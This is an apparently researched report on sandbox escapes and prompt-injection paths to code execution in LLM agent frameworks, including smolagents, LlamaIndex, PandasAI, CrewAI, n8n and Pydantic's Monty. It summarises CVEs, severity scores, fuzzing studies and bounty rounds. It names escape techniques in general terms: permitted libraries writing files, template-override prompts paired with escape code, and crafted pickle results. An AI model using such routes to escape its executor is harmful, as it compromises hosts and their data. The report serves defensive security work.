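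This step suggests that blocking more dunder methods would not have been enough. The executor also interprets the bodies of methods that a program defines, so it could have blocked the code's access to the frame, but it allowed the operation. Unless Hugging Face blocks that access or keeps the import list where the program cannot reach it, an attacker whose code is blocked in one kind of method can put it somewhere else.

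VulDB says it contacted Hugging Face early and received no response. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* lists the text-conversion route as open in every version from 1.21.0 onwards, with no fixed version. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), which includes data from October, lists no fixed version either.

Developers who rely on automated scanners may not learn of the flaw. NVD lists only 1.25.0.dev0, the development version that Eric-z tested, as vulnerable, so a scanner that matches versions exactly would not flag a published release. The CVE record for CVE-2025-5120 covers every version before 1.17.0, but OSV lists only 1.14.0, so someone running 1.16.0 might also receive no warning.

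### Harm through permitted libraries

In other reports about LocalPythonExecutor, the code does not escape but uses a library that can do more than the developer realised when permitting it.

In July 2025 Ben Williams of NCC Group tested an example from Hugging Face's own course on agents, for which more than 100,000 people had signed up. The example gives an agent six extra libraries, including pandas and numpy, without warning that some of them can read and write files. Williams created an agent with the same six libraries and no tools. The test script used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and made two requests:

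- The first asked the agent to print the contents of Python files that might belong to an agent, such as `config.py` and `secrets.py`. It told the model to use only pandas, numpy and Python's `json` module, and not to call `open`.
- The second asked it to create a Python file containing one harmless line, using only pandas or numpy.

Both worked, though not every time. The second is more serious, because an attacker who can overwrite the agent's source code can run any code on the host the next time the agent starts. The executor did not block the code once the model had written it. Williams typed the requests directly, so the test does not measure how often a model would obey the same instructions hidden in a web page.

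A similar problem, recorded as *CVE-2026-2654*, arises if a developer permits `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages. The model's code can then send requests to any address the host can reach, which may include internal services that are closed to the internet. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, since an outsider gets the server to make the request. NVD lists version 1.24.0 as affected, and Snyk lists every version, with no fix.

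Whether this is a vulnerability in smolagents is debatable. The developer asked for web access, which none of the default modules offers so directly, and the executor provided it. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654* fairly calls it a design weakness, because developers can permit the library but the executor gives them no control over the addresses. To let an agent read a weather service, a developer must also give it access to the company's internal network, unless they write a tool that accepts only certain addresses or restrict the network outside Python.

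Better checks in the interpreter would do little about either problem. Saving a table to disk is a normal use of pandas, and the call returns nothing suspicious. To tell safe calls from unsafe ones, Hugging Face would need to review the functions of every library a developer might add, and repeat the review whenever a library changed.

### Scores from 2.1 to 10

The severity scores for these escapes vary so much that they give developers little guidance. All the scores use version 3 of CVSS, in which a scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw and a formula turns the answers into a number. The answers below come from the CVE records and from GCVE's *GHSA-6v92-r5mx-h5fx* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory on CVE-2025-5120. Harm is listed for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order.

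| Flaw | Scorer | Score | Must a user take part? | Does damage spread beyond the component? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | huntr | 7.6 | Yes | No | Low, high, low |
| CVE-2025-5120 | GitHub | 9.9 | No | Yes | Low, high, low |
| CVE-2025-5120 | NVD | 10.0 | No | Yes | High, high, high |
| CVE-2025-9959 | JFrog | 7.6 | Yes | No | Low, high, low |
| CVE-2026-4963 | VulDB | 6.3 | Yes | No | Low, low, low |
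| CVE-2026-4963 | NVD | 10.0 | No | Yes | High, high, high |

Whether an attack requires a user to take part depends on the agent. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for someone to ask the agent to read it, but an attacker with access to a public chatbot can type the request directly. Huntr's CVSS score for CVE-2025-5120 is 7.6, and it rises to 8.6 if the only change is that no user interaction is required.

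The rest of the gap between huntr's and GitHub's scores comes from whether the damage extends beyond the component. It does if the executor is a sandbox, because code that escapes has crossed from one protected area into another. If the executor is merely part of the host process, the code had no boundary to cross. huntr is inconsistent on this point, since it describes the flaw as undermining a "core security boundary" but scores it as if the damage stays within the component.

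VulDB rates all three kinds of harm as low, which is hard to reconcile with its own reports of full remote code execution. Code that escapes has the same permissions as the host process, so NVD's higher ratings fit a typical deployment better. Lower ratings would make sense if the whole agent already ran in a container with no credentials or valuable data, but VulDB cannot assume that in a public score.

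Different versions of CVSS widen the range further. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists three scores from VulDB: 2.1 (low) under version 4, 6.3 (medium) under version 3 and 7.5 (high) under version 2. With NVD's 10.0, the same flaw has every severity label from low to critical. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963* instead gives VulDB's version 4 score as 5.3, based on the same answers. The 2.1 appears to include a reduction because the only known exploit is a demonstration. That reduction reflects how likely an attack was in March 2026 more than how much damage one would do.

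The web-request flaw has a similar spread, with scores of 5.3, 6.5 and 9.8 in Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026).

For both CVE-2025-5120 and CVE-2026-4963, CISA judged that a demonstration exploit exists, that attackers cannot readily automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives partial control. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In October 2026 its estimate was about 25% for CVE-2025-5120, according to GCVE, and less than 1% for CVE-2026-4963, the newer flaw, which unlike the older one has no known fix.

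Developers can learn more by asking the scorers' questions about their own agent. Any of the three escapes is critical if strangers can influence what the model reads and the process either holds credentials or can reach private systems.

### From "more secure" to "not a security sandbox"

Hugging Face's description of the executor changed as the escapes accumulated. In the earliest version of its security guide, it called the executor a "more secure" interpreter that it had rebuilt from the ground up. It added that the executor was "not watertight", because a model trained to do harm could still cause damage, but considered this unlikely if developers had chosen the model themselves. Developers who wanted to be "extra cautious" could run the code remotely.

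By version 1.13.0, the guide stated that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure and that isolation was the only secure way to run model-written code. It still claimed that targeted attacks required a tampered model, although the same page listed prompt injection and public access as separate dangers. Like the earliest version, it also reported that Hugging Face had never observed any damage in its own use, which is weak evidence of security if nobody was attacking the interpreter.

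The project's clearest warning appeared in the README file of *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), released on 14 May. It said that the executor "is not a security sandbox", that it can be bypassed, and that developers must not use it to run untrusted code. However, the technical reference for the same version still described the executor as ["suitable for running untrusted code"](#).

 Hugging Face published that sentence more than nine months after the fix for CVE-2025-9959.

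In the reference for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face now states, as it already had in the README, that the executor is not a security sandbox, and directs developers to a remote executor for untrusted code. The remote options listed in Hugging Face's *smolagents*, the package's page for 1.26.0, are Docker and three commercial services. The list no longer includes the WebAssembly executor that JFrog recommended in 2025.

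The warning is now accurate, but the easiest way to start has barely changed. Local execution was the default in 1.13.0, and VulDB's reports from March 2026 still describe it as the default. The first example on the page for 1.26.0 creates an agent with a web-search tool and does not choose an executor. Anyone who copies it presumably gets the local executor and an agent that reads untrusted web pages. LangChain made developers write "allow dangerous code" into their programs before PALChain would start. The smolagents example has no such step, so a developer can run untrusted code locally without seeing the warning.

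## The same flaw in LlamaIndex, PandasAI, CrewAI and n8n, and how common it is

Like LangChain and Hugging Face, the developers of LlamaIndex, PandasAI, CrewAI and n8n relied on filters to contain Python code, and researchers got past each filter. Unusually, CrewAI used its filter only as a backup for a container. Two research groups have also searched systematically for such flaws and found them in most of the frameworks and agents they examined.

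### Questions about tables: LlamaIndex and PandasAI

LlamaIndex is a framework that connects language models to a user's own data. One of its components, `PandasQueryEngine`, answers questions about tables by having the model write code for the data library pandas. If a user asks for the average price in a table of bagels, the model might reply:

```python
df["price"].mean()
```

LlamaIndex runs this expression on the table, here called `df`, and returns the average. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that LlamaIndex ran whatever the model wrote without checking it. The flaw was assigned CVE-2023-39662, with a severity score of 9.8. LlamaIndex then added a function named `safe_eval` to filter the code, but the researchers bypassed it through a third-party library. Permitted modules were also a weak point in smolagents.

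PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables in plain language, ran the model's code in a custom sandbox, an earlier form of filter that limited the keywords and functions the code could use. Liu, Deng and colleagues praised the developers' security awareness but still escaped the sandbox by following references from one Python object to another.

The researchers first had to get the model to write the harmful code. PandasAI places each question inside a long template that describes the table and asks for code to answer it. A short malicious request seemed out of place there, and the model often ignored or refused it. The attack worked only when the researchers combined wording that overrode the template with code that escaped the sandbox. The template protected PandasAI by accident, and a developer who saw simple attacks fail could easily have thought the sandbox had stopped them.

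These escapes are recorded as CVE-2023-39660 and CVE-2023-39661, both with scores of 9.8. A third record, CVE-2023-40976, covers code that could read and write files without escaping the sandbox.

### CrewAI's backup executor

CrewAI is a framework in which several agents share a task. Its Code Interpreter Tool normally ran model-written Python in a Docker container, which separates the code from the rest of the machine. When the tool could not reach Docker, it ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted executor with a deny list of modules.

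CrewAI's deny list left out `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python code call functions written in C. Code that can call C functions doesn't need most of the modules the list blocked. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported the gap, and CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) made it public on 30 March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives it a score of 9.6.

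A separate record, CVE-2026-2287, covers the switch to SandboxPython. The CERT Coordination Center says CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked at the start of every run and that it had documented the fallback. It conceded that users might expect Docker to protect them throughout, and that the silent switch could leave code less isolated than they thought. Both agree that the code still ran when Docker was missing.

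The tool is only as secure as its backup, because an attacker can keep trying until the tool uses it. If Docker is unavailable on a random 1% of runs, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of reaching SandboxPython at least once. Real outages tend to last for a while, so an attacker might have to wait longer for one but could then reach SandboxPython repeatedly. On a machine without Docker, SandboxPython was the only executor the tool had.

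The developer would probably not notice the switch from a container to SandboxPython. A simple calculation gives the same result in both, so testing the agent's answers would not reveal the change. CrewAI advised users who needed strict isolation to make sure Docker was available. They could check this when they installed the agent, but Docker might stop months later because of an update or a full disk.

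It is safer to fail closed, which means refusing to run the code and raising an error, but the agent then stops working whenever Docker does. This may make fallbacks attractive to developers, because users complain immediately when an agent stops working, but not when it silently starts running code outside a container.

CrewAI first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the deny list, improve its warnings and consider an option to fail closed. By 20 May it had removed the whole tool, including the Docker route, and it now directs developers to external sandbox services. This went further than LangChain's opt-in for PALChain or Hugging Face's warnings about smolagents, because no weak executor remains for a developer to use by mistake.

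The same advisory covers two flaws unrelated to running code. CrewAI's search tools accepted any web address, including internal ones, and its JSON loader would read any file on the server. An attacker who could influence the agent could use these flaws to steal credentials even if code could not escape the container. CrewAI has since added checks on file paths and web addresses.

### n8n: a new runner and six more flaws

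n8n is a platform for automating business processes. Users build workflows from steps, and a Code node lets them write a step in Python. Attacks on this node require an account with permission to edit workflows, so the attacker can type the code directly without having to manipulate a model.

The node originally used Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, inside Node.js, the JavaScript environment that runs n8n. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail*, published on 26 December 2025, describes how a user could run any command on the host with the same rights as n8n. The flaw affected every release from 1.0.0 until 2.0.0. BeyondMachines' *Critical sandbox bypass reported in n8n automation platform* lists a score of 9.9 and reports that n8n had not isolated the Python code from Node.js.

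Pyodide is safer when it runs in the visitor's browser. Liu, Deng and colleagues found two apps that ran it this way, so harmful code could not reach the app's server. In n8n, Pyodide ran on the server, inside the application it was meant to protect.

n8n had already built a replacement, a task runner that used native Python behind a new set of restrictions. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* lists the runner as optional from version 1.111.0 and as the default from 2.0.0. On 18 January 2026, only 23 days after NVD published the Pyodide flaw, JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001651077* (2026) announced an escape from the runner. Natan Nehorai, who had also found the dunder-method escape from smolagents, combined string formatting with exception handling. Both features had already let code past RestrictedPython's guards, in 2023 and 2024. n8n had strengthened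 its sandbox as well as adding the runner, as Nehorai (2026) notes in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*.

Five more records followed by the end of June. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25115* gives the first escape the maximum score of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes the second to insufficient limits on certain built-in objects, and Lutra Security's *n8n has Arbitrary File Read via Python Code Node Sandbox Escape* (2026) gives its date. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) cover two more escapes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) describes a less serious flaw, in which bypassing the runner's AST check could expose environment variables under some settings.

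| Published | CVE | Weak point | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68668 | Pyodide not isolated from Node.js | 2.0.0 |
| 18 January 2026 | CVE-2026-0863 | String formatting and exception handling | 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-25115 | Unspecified | 2.4.8 |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27494 | Access to certain built-in objects | 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 |
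| 4 May 2026 | CVE-2026-42234 | Unspecified | 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1 |
| 23 June 2026 | CVE-2026-49444 | Input validation | 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4 |
| 30 June 2026 | CVE-2026-56777 | AST check | 2.25.7 and 2.26.2 |

The damage from these escapes depended on where the runner was. In internal mode, which NVD calls the default, an escape could give the attacker control of the whole n8n host. In external mode the runner has its own container, and according to GCVE (2026) the attacker's code stayed inside it. GitLab considers a lower severity appropriate in that case. The attacker might still interfere with other users' tasks on the same runner.

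### Tracing a path from a prompt to exec

Liu, Deng and colleagues found the LlamaIndex and PandasAI flaws with LLMSmith, a tool they built to measure how widespread the problem was. The tool starts from functions that can run code or commands, such as exec and eval, and searches a framework's files for the functions that call them. It then searches for the callers of those functions, and continues until it reaches one that a developer would use directly. One such call chain in LangChain led from the function that creates a pandas agent to exec.

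Working backwards saves time because LLMSmith can skip most of the code. It took less than five seconds on LangChain, which had over 1,600 Python files. An existing tool that maps the whole codebase had produced nothing after 24 hours.

The researchers checked each call chain by hand, because a chain alone does not prove that a user's input can reach the dangerous function. Of the 51 chains they found in 11 frameworks, 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. They reported 20 vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed 17 of them. Auto-GPT was the only framework with none, because it ran code in Docker containers. The findings included CVE-2023-36095 in PALChain.

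An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws with a prompt; the other three required a crafted file or a direct web request. In 11 of those 17 cases, the researchers describe the framework as executing code without any checks. The other six involved getting past a sandbox or an earlier fix, and were all in LlamaIndex, PandasAI and a smaller library called pandas-llm.

The researchers then tested 51 public apps that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. They had the source code of 24 and found the other 27 through app directories and social networks. A model without an interpreter may invent a plausible result, so they asked each app for results that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string.

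The researchers successfully attacked 17 apps, running code on the servers of 16 and manipulating the database of the other. They could gain lasting control of the server in 14 cases, and full administrator rights in four of those. In seven of the 16 code-execution attacks, they only had to ask the app to run a command.

The researchers chose apps that were likely to be vulnerable, so the one-in-three success rate does not apply to AI apps in general. It may also understate the danger to working apps that run code. Thirteen of the 51 apps were broken and ten could not execute code, which leaves 17 successes among the remaining 28. The success rate was much higher for apps with public source code (14 of 24) than for the others (3 of 27). The researchers attribute this to the advantage of reading the code, but part of the gap arises because nine of the ten apps that could not run code were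 in the second group.

### Testing finished agents with generated requests

These results describe the early years of such apps. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found that the problem had continued. The study tested finished agents by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. An ordinary fuzzer alters inputs more or less at random, but an agent responds only to requests its model can interpret.

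Their tool, AgentFuzz, therefore has a language model write the requests. AgentFuzz finds the code path that leads to a dangerous function, and the model bases its request on the names of the classes and functions along that path. If the path runs through a class for searching documents, the model writes a request to search for a document. AgentFuzz then measures how close the agent came to the dangerous function and rewrites the request, either to make the agent use a different tool or to satisfy a condition in the code. It reports a vulnerability only when a harmless test value from the request reaches the dangerous function.

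The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents, each with a web interface and more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It examined 828 calls to dangerous functions and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, including database command injection as well as code execution. When the researchers replaced the harmless test values with real attacks, all 34 worked. Fourteen attacks needed wording that overcame the model's instructions or safety training, but only five needed code that escaped a sandbox.

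Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that many developers had put their defences in the prompt instead of the code. The prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for instance, included an instruction that the model "must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks". This defence depends on the model recognising attacks that attackers have good reason to disguise.

To find out what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers reviewed 83 of the calls it had passed as safe. In 78, the user could not control what reached the function, and in four, the developers had added strict checks. The agent BiSheng, for example, let only certain numbers through to eval. The remaining call was vulnerable. This would suggest about ten more among all the calls that AgentFuzz passed, but an estimate from one case is very rough.

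The two studies' results differ for some projects. AgentFuzz found three vulnerabilities in AutoGPT and none in PandasAI, whereas the earlier study found none in AutoGPT and three in PandasAI. The agents had changed in the meantime, and AgentFuzz spent only five minutes on each dangerous call, so its failure to find a flaw in PandasAI is weak evidence that the library was safe. The AgentFuzz researchers also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, and it found 10 of the 35 known vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The earlier study had removed false alarms by hand.

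AgentFuzz was also cheap enough for an attacker to run. Model use cost at most $6.90 per agent on average, and finding each vulnerability took about two hours.

### Flaws that need a model, and models that repair them

Counts from public records depend heavily on the definition used. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers 221 vulnerabilities of 14 types in agent apps. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) counts only cases in which the attack has to pass through a language model.

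The LiLCVE dataset was drawn from 2,888 records for 230 open-source AI components listed on huntr. Five researchers classified each record independently, and only 116 met the criteria for inclusion. Of these, 41 required a model to take part in the attack, and the other 75 were flaws in model-based systems that an attacker could exploit without involving the model. In 20 of the 41, the largest group, the system ran code or expressions written by the model. The 41 make up only about 1.4% of the records collected, but they tend to be severe, and 21 were rated critical. n8n's flaws would probably not count among the 41, because the attacker writes the Python directly.

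Ma and colleagues then tested whether models could repair the 116 flaws. They paired five repair programs with four models and accepted a patch only if it blocked several versions of the attack and kept the software's normal features working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws in the dataset.

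This average is a poor guide to the best current tools. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never repaired more than 15% of the flaws that involved a model, while the newer GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 22 of 41 when paired with the repair program OpenHands. That combination also fixed 15 of the 20 code-execution flaws, which are easier than most, probably because the faulty call to exec or eval is in one obvious place. Later models would probably do better.

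The failed repairs are more informative, because many resemble the incomplete fixes that human developers have made. The most common failure was a patch that preserved the software's features but still allowed some version of the attack. Such patches made up 27% to 44% of failed attempts, depending on the repair program.

A patch for CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in LlamaIndex, failed in the opposite way. LlamaIndex ran database queries written by the model, and a malicious query could use SQLite's command for attaching a second database to create files on the host. The repair program's patch searched each query for dangerous keywords, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's own developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the action itself, regardless of the query's text. PALChain's checks had the same weakness as the failed patch.

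### Testing the environment around the code

Developers may not know what their environment allows, as CrewAI's silent fallback shows. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 Python tests that imitate malicious code. Nineteen check whether code can collect information about the machine and its files, 17 whether it can alter files or their permissions, eight whether it can contact the outside world, and seven whether it can carry out destructive operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system.

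The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, which executes untrusted code in tightly restricted containers. Dyff blocked all outside communication and all the destructive operations, but it let the code read environment variables that included keys and network addresses, so the researchers reviewed the configuration. On an ordinary research laptop, the tests were able to send data out by every route tried and to shut down the machine.

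For the riskier tests on Dyff, the researchers checked whether the code had the necessary permissions instead of carrying out the operation, so some of these results are inferences. They tested only one platform, and the suite does not search for flaws in the container software.

The tests suit containers better than restricted executors. Each one attempts a forbidden operation in the obvious way, usually by importing a standard module. An executor with a deny list could block nearly all of them and appear secure, even though an attacker could use a module missing from the list. Developers who use such a suite should therefore run it without the Python filter, to learn what code could do after an escape. CrewAI's users would also have needed to repeat the tests with Docker switched off.

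### How often attackers use these flaws

The studies count flaws that researchers found by searching for them. Neither the studies nor CVE counts measure how often attackers exploit those flaws. CVE counts also depend on how many people are looking. n8n's new runner accumulated six CVEs in less than six months, perhaps partly because the Pyodide flaw drew attention to it.

Public records contain little evidence about exploitation. MITRE's *Sandbox escape in n8n Python task runner allows for arbitrary code execution* includes CISA's assessment from two days after the flaw became public. CISA knew of a demonstration but recorded no real attacks. It judged that a successful attack would give total control, but that attackers could not readily automate one. Exploit Intel's *CrewAI 1.0* (2026) lists the same judgements for the gap in SandboxPython, along with an Exploit Prediction Scoring System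 estimate of a 0.44% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

These figures are weak evidence that the flaws are harmless. CISA can record only the attacks it learns about, and an attack on an agent may leave few traces. The harmful instruction might be a sentence on a web page, and the resulting code runs in the same process as the agent's legitimate work. An operator who does not log the agent's inputs and the code it ran may be unable to reconstruct what happened. The prediction score applies to a flaw in general, so the risk to a particular public agent that still has the flaw could be much higher.

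None of these studies had the data to estimate how often attackers succeed. That would require logs of prompts and executed code from a large sample of deployed agents, and a count of the agents that expose the vulnerable functions to strangers.

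## Running the code outside the host's Python: containers, remote machines and Monty

LangChain, Hugging Face and CrewAI all now advise developers to run untrusted model-written code outside the host's Python process. Developers can run the standard interpreter in a container or on another machine, so that a boundary outside Python confines the code. Or they can use a different interpreter that has no operations for accessing the host. Pydantic, which makes a popular Python data-validation library, took the second approach in 2026 with an interpreter called Monty.

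### What crosses into a container

Suppose the host holds Olivia's $23 in a variable named `money`, and the model writes `answer = money - 15`. With LocalPythonExecutor, smolagents would carry out this line in the host process. With DockerExecutor, the line runs in a container, in a Jupyter kernel, which is a Python process that receives code over a network connection and keeps its variables between runs. The host sends the kernel the value of `money` and then the line of code as text. According to Hugging Face, the host gets back the result, the printed output and a marker showing whether the result is the agent's final answer. The executors for the commercial services E2B, Modal and Blaxel return the same things from the provider's machines.

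When code running in a container opens a file, it opens one of the container's files, so the host doesn't need a filter that recognises dangerous code. The developer still decides what to put in the container and which network addresses it can reach. If the container holds a copy of the customer database and has an open internet connection, the code can send customer data out even though the host is protected.

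Tools are harder to move into a container than numbers. For example, a tool that looks up orders in a database is a function on the host that needs the database password. If the developer copies both into the container, harmful code there can read the password. If the tool stays on the host, someone has to build a way for the code to call it and decide which calls to accept. This is why remote code in smolagents 1.13.0 could not call a second agent.

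A proxy can solve part of this problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who often tests sandboxes, describes one that lets code connect only to approved addresses and can add the credential to a request without revealing it to the agent. Harmful code cannot steal the credential but can still misuse it in any request the proxy allows.

### How a returned result can undo the isolation

The host and the container have to convert every value they exchange into bytes and back. JSON works for numbers, text and lists, but not for every Python object. Python's own format, pickle, can store many more kinds of object because it records instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can include function calls, which Python runs when it loads the data.

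Harmful code that controls the container can therefore send back a crafted pickle, without exploiting any flaw in Docker. When the host unpickles this supposed result, it runs the attacker's instructions with the host process's full privileges.

In smolagents 1.26.0, the remote executors serialize objects only as JSON by default and raise an error if an object cannot be converted. The `allow_pickle` setting turns on a fallback to pickle, which Hugging Face calls the legacy mode. Hugging Face advises developers to use this mode only if they fully trust the environment where the code runs. Developers usually choose a container because they do not trust the code, so few can meet that condition.

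### Where an escape from a container leads

Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with their host machine, so code can escape by exploiting a kernel flaw. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* notes that code escaping from a local Docker container reaches the application's own host, whereas code escaping from a hosted service reaches one of the provider's machines. To use a hosted service, however, the developer has to send the code and its data to the provider. Virtual machines have their own kernels, but Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an ordinary one did not contain a capable AI agent.

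### Monty: a Python without the host

Pydantic wrote Monty in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* explains that Monty parses source code with the parser from Ruff, a tool for checking Python code, and then compiles it into its own bytecode. A virtual machine, which here means a program that executes instructions and not a simulated computer, runs the bytecode. Monty uses neither CPython nor any library written in C.

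When it launched Monty in February 2026, Pydantic argued that the usual approach to sandboxing is backwards, because it starts with a complete system and tries to remove the dangerous parts. Monty starts with almost nothing, and the developer adds what the program needs. Without additions, a program can calculate, print, read the clock and get random numbers. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, it cannot open a file, read an environment variable or connect to the network, because the interpreter has no operations for doing these things.

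Suppose a bakery's host program offers a function named `bagel_price`, which looks up prices in a database. The model writes:

```python
price = bagel_price("sesame")
bagels = 23 // price
print(bagels)
```

Monty handles the program as follows:

1. It parses and compiles all three lines.
2. On the first line, it finds no `bagel_price` among its own names and looks for it among those that the host has supplied. It then pauses and gives the host the function's name and the argument, "sesame".
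3. The host runs the real function in its own process, queries the database and returns 3.
4. Monty resumes with `price` set to 3, calculates 7 and prints it.

The program receives the number but never the database connection or the password. This avoids the difficulty with tools in containers, because the tool stays on the host and the interpreter has a built-in way to call it. While the program is paused, the host can also save the program's entire state in a few kilobytes and resume it days later on another machine. A bakery could use this to wait for a person to approve a large order.

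### What Monty leaves out

Monty launched without classes, `match` statements or `with` blocks. It now has all three, but Pydantic's *Limitations* still lists many gaps. Programs cannot delete a variable with `del`, write a generator function or define custom exceptions. Monty includes parts of about 30 standard modules, such as those for mathematics, dates and JSON. Pydantic deliberately left out `subprocess`, `socket` and `ctypes` because they would breach the sandbox. Other modules, such as `enum`, are missing only because nobody has added them yet.

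Third-party packages do not work in Monty. So agents that answer questions about tables by writing pandas code, like those in LlamaIndex and PandasAI, could not switch to it unless their developers provided each table operation as a host function.

For shorter programs, Monty's missing features matter less to a model than they would to a human programmer. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, points out that models are good at working from error messages, so they can rewrite a program to avoid a missing feature. Monty's messages help with this. For example, Pydantic documents that a program that tries to extend the built-in integer type receives an error that names the type and states which classes it may extend. Monty also rejects much of the unsupported syntax before running anything, so these failures cannot leave a task half done.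 Samuel Colvin, Monty's creator, said in Talk Python's *Monty* (2026) that he was amazed by how rarely models needed classes.

Each retry requires another call to the model, which can take seconds. A developer who chooses Monty for its speed could lose the whole advantage if the model often writes code that Monty rejects.

### Start-up times and set-up effort

Pydantic, which makes Monty, measured how long several sandboxes took to start and return the result of `1 + 1`, and then to run ten short commands.

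| Sandbox | Start | Ten commands | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exec, with no protection | 0.1 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Monty, with a worker process ready | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Docker on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| Hosted sandbox (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Pyodide on the same machine | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Pydantic timed Monty with a worker process already running, but timed the other sandboxes from a cold start. Starting Monty's worker as well takes about 5 ms, still far quicker than Docker. The larger advantage is that Monty keeps variables between commands, while Pydantic ran the others in a way that did not, so each command had to repeat all the earlier ones. The Jupyter kernel in smolagents' Docker executor keeps its variables, so ten commands there should take much less than 700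 ms.

Most start-up figures for the other sandboxes come from a single measurement each, and start-up times vary on hosted services. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce this. According to Hugging Face, Blaxel's machines wake from hibernation in less than 25 ms.

Even the slower startup times are short compared with the time a model takes. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent compared the weather in London and Paris by writing a program for Monty. The agent called the model twice and took 9.1 seconds in total. Starting a Docker container, which takes 900 ms, would add about a tenth. The delay matters more to a service that starts a new sandbox for each of thousands of short scripts.

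For many developers, set-up effort is probably the stronger reason to keep using an in-process executor. Calling exec takes one line. Docker needs a background service and a container image, and it cannot be installed with pip. A hosted sandbox needs an account and access tokens, and Pydantic notes that some companies' purchasing rules forbid such a dependency. Someone trying out smolagents can get a working agent without any of this. Monty competes with in-process executors on convenience, since it installs like any other Python package and the download is about 4.5 MB.

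### Which escape routes disappear

A program running in Monty can go from a class to its parents, but every object it finds belongs to Monty, and none can open a file on the host by itself. Monty also lacks many of the features that attackers used in CPython. Its functions do not have the attributes that lead to a module's variables, and `__import__` does not exist. It has no generator functions, and therefore no generator frames, which exploits have used to get past both RestrictedPython and LocalPythonExecutor.

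Monty provides `eval` and `exec`, which LangChain banned from PALChain in its first check. Code run through them stays inside Monty under the same limits as the code that called them, so they give an attacker no additional access.

These escapes all relied on CPython working as designed. An attacker on Monty has to find a bug in the interpreter, misuse something the developer supplied, or exhaust the machine's resources.

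### Bugs in the interpreter: three bounty rounds

In its launch article, Pydantic wrote that several people seemed to have tried hard to break out of Monty and that nobody had succeeded. In April 2026 it put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored there. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs read the secret in less than 48 hours.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty postmortem* traces the escape to two mistakes. The first was Pydantic's use of Rust blocks marked "unsafe" to let Monty's objects refer to one another efficiently. Rust normally guarantees that a program never uses memory it has already released, but unsafe blocks can bypass this protection, so the code was safe only if Monty never released an object still in use. The second mistake was in the garbage collector, which finds and releases unused objects. It missed a list that Monty was sorting,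 so an attacker could get the list released early, replace it with their own data and run code outside the sandbox.

Version 0.0.16 made the garbage collector keep every object that the unsafe blocks relied on at the time. Pydantic then reviewed all the unsafe blocks itself and said it was confident that no similar flaws remained, but acknowledged that the collector's design could still allow another object to be overlooked in future.

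Pydantic credited Monty's design for the fact that people had found only this one flaw in over a million attacks. The number is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the requests may have been harmless tests or repeats, and the secret was exposed within two days. In *Hack Monty 2*, Colvin (2026) more cautiously noted that 1.5 million requests do not cover every possible attack.

The second round offered $10,000, with funding from Hugging Face and the software company Prefect. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, it ran from 30 May to August without an escape, although participants reported crashes and problems with resource limits. This is better evidence than the February statement, since the prize was public and participants could study the first winner's method. A third round, offering up to $20,000, followed in August. Pydantic now runs a continuous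 bounty, and its listing for version 1.7.0, published on 24 November, marks Monty as ready for production (Pydantic (2026)).

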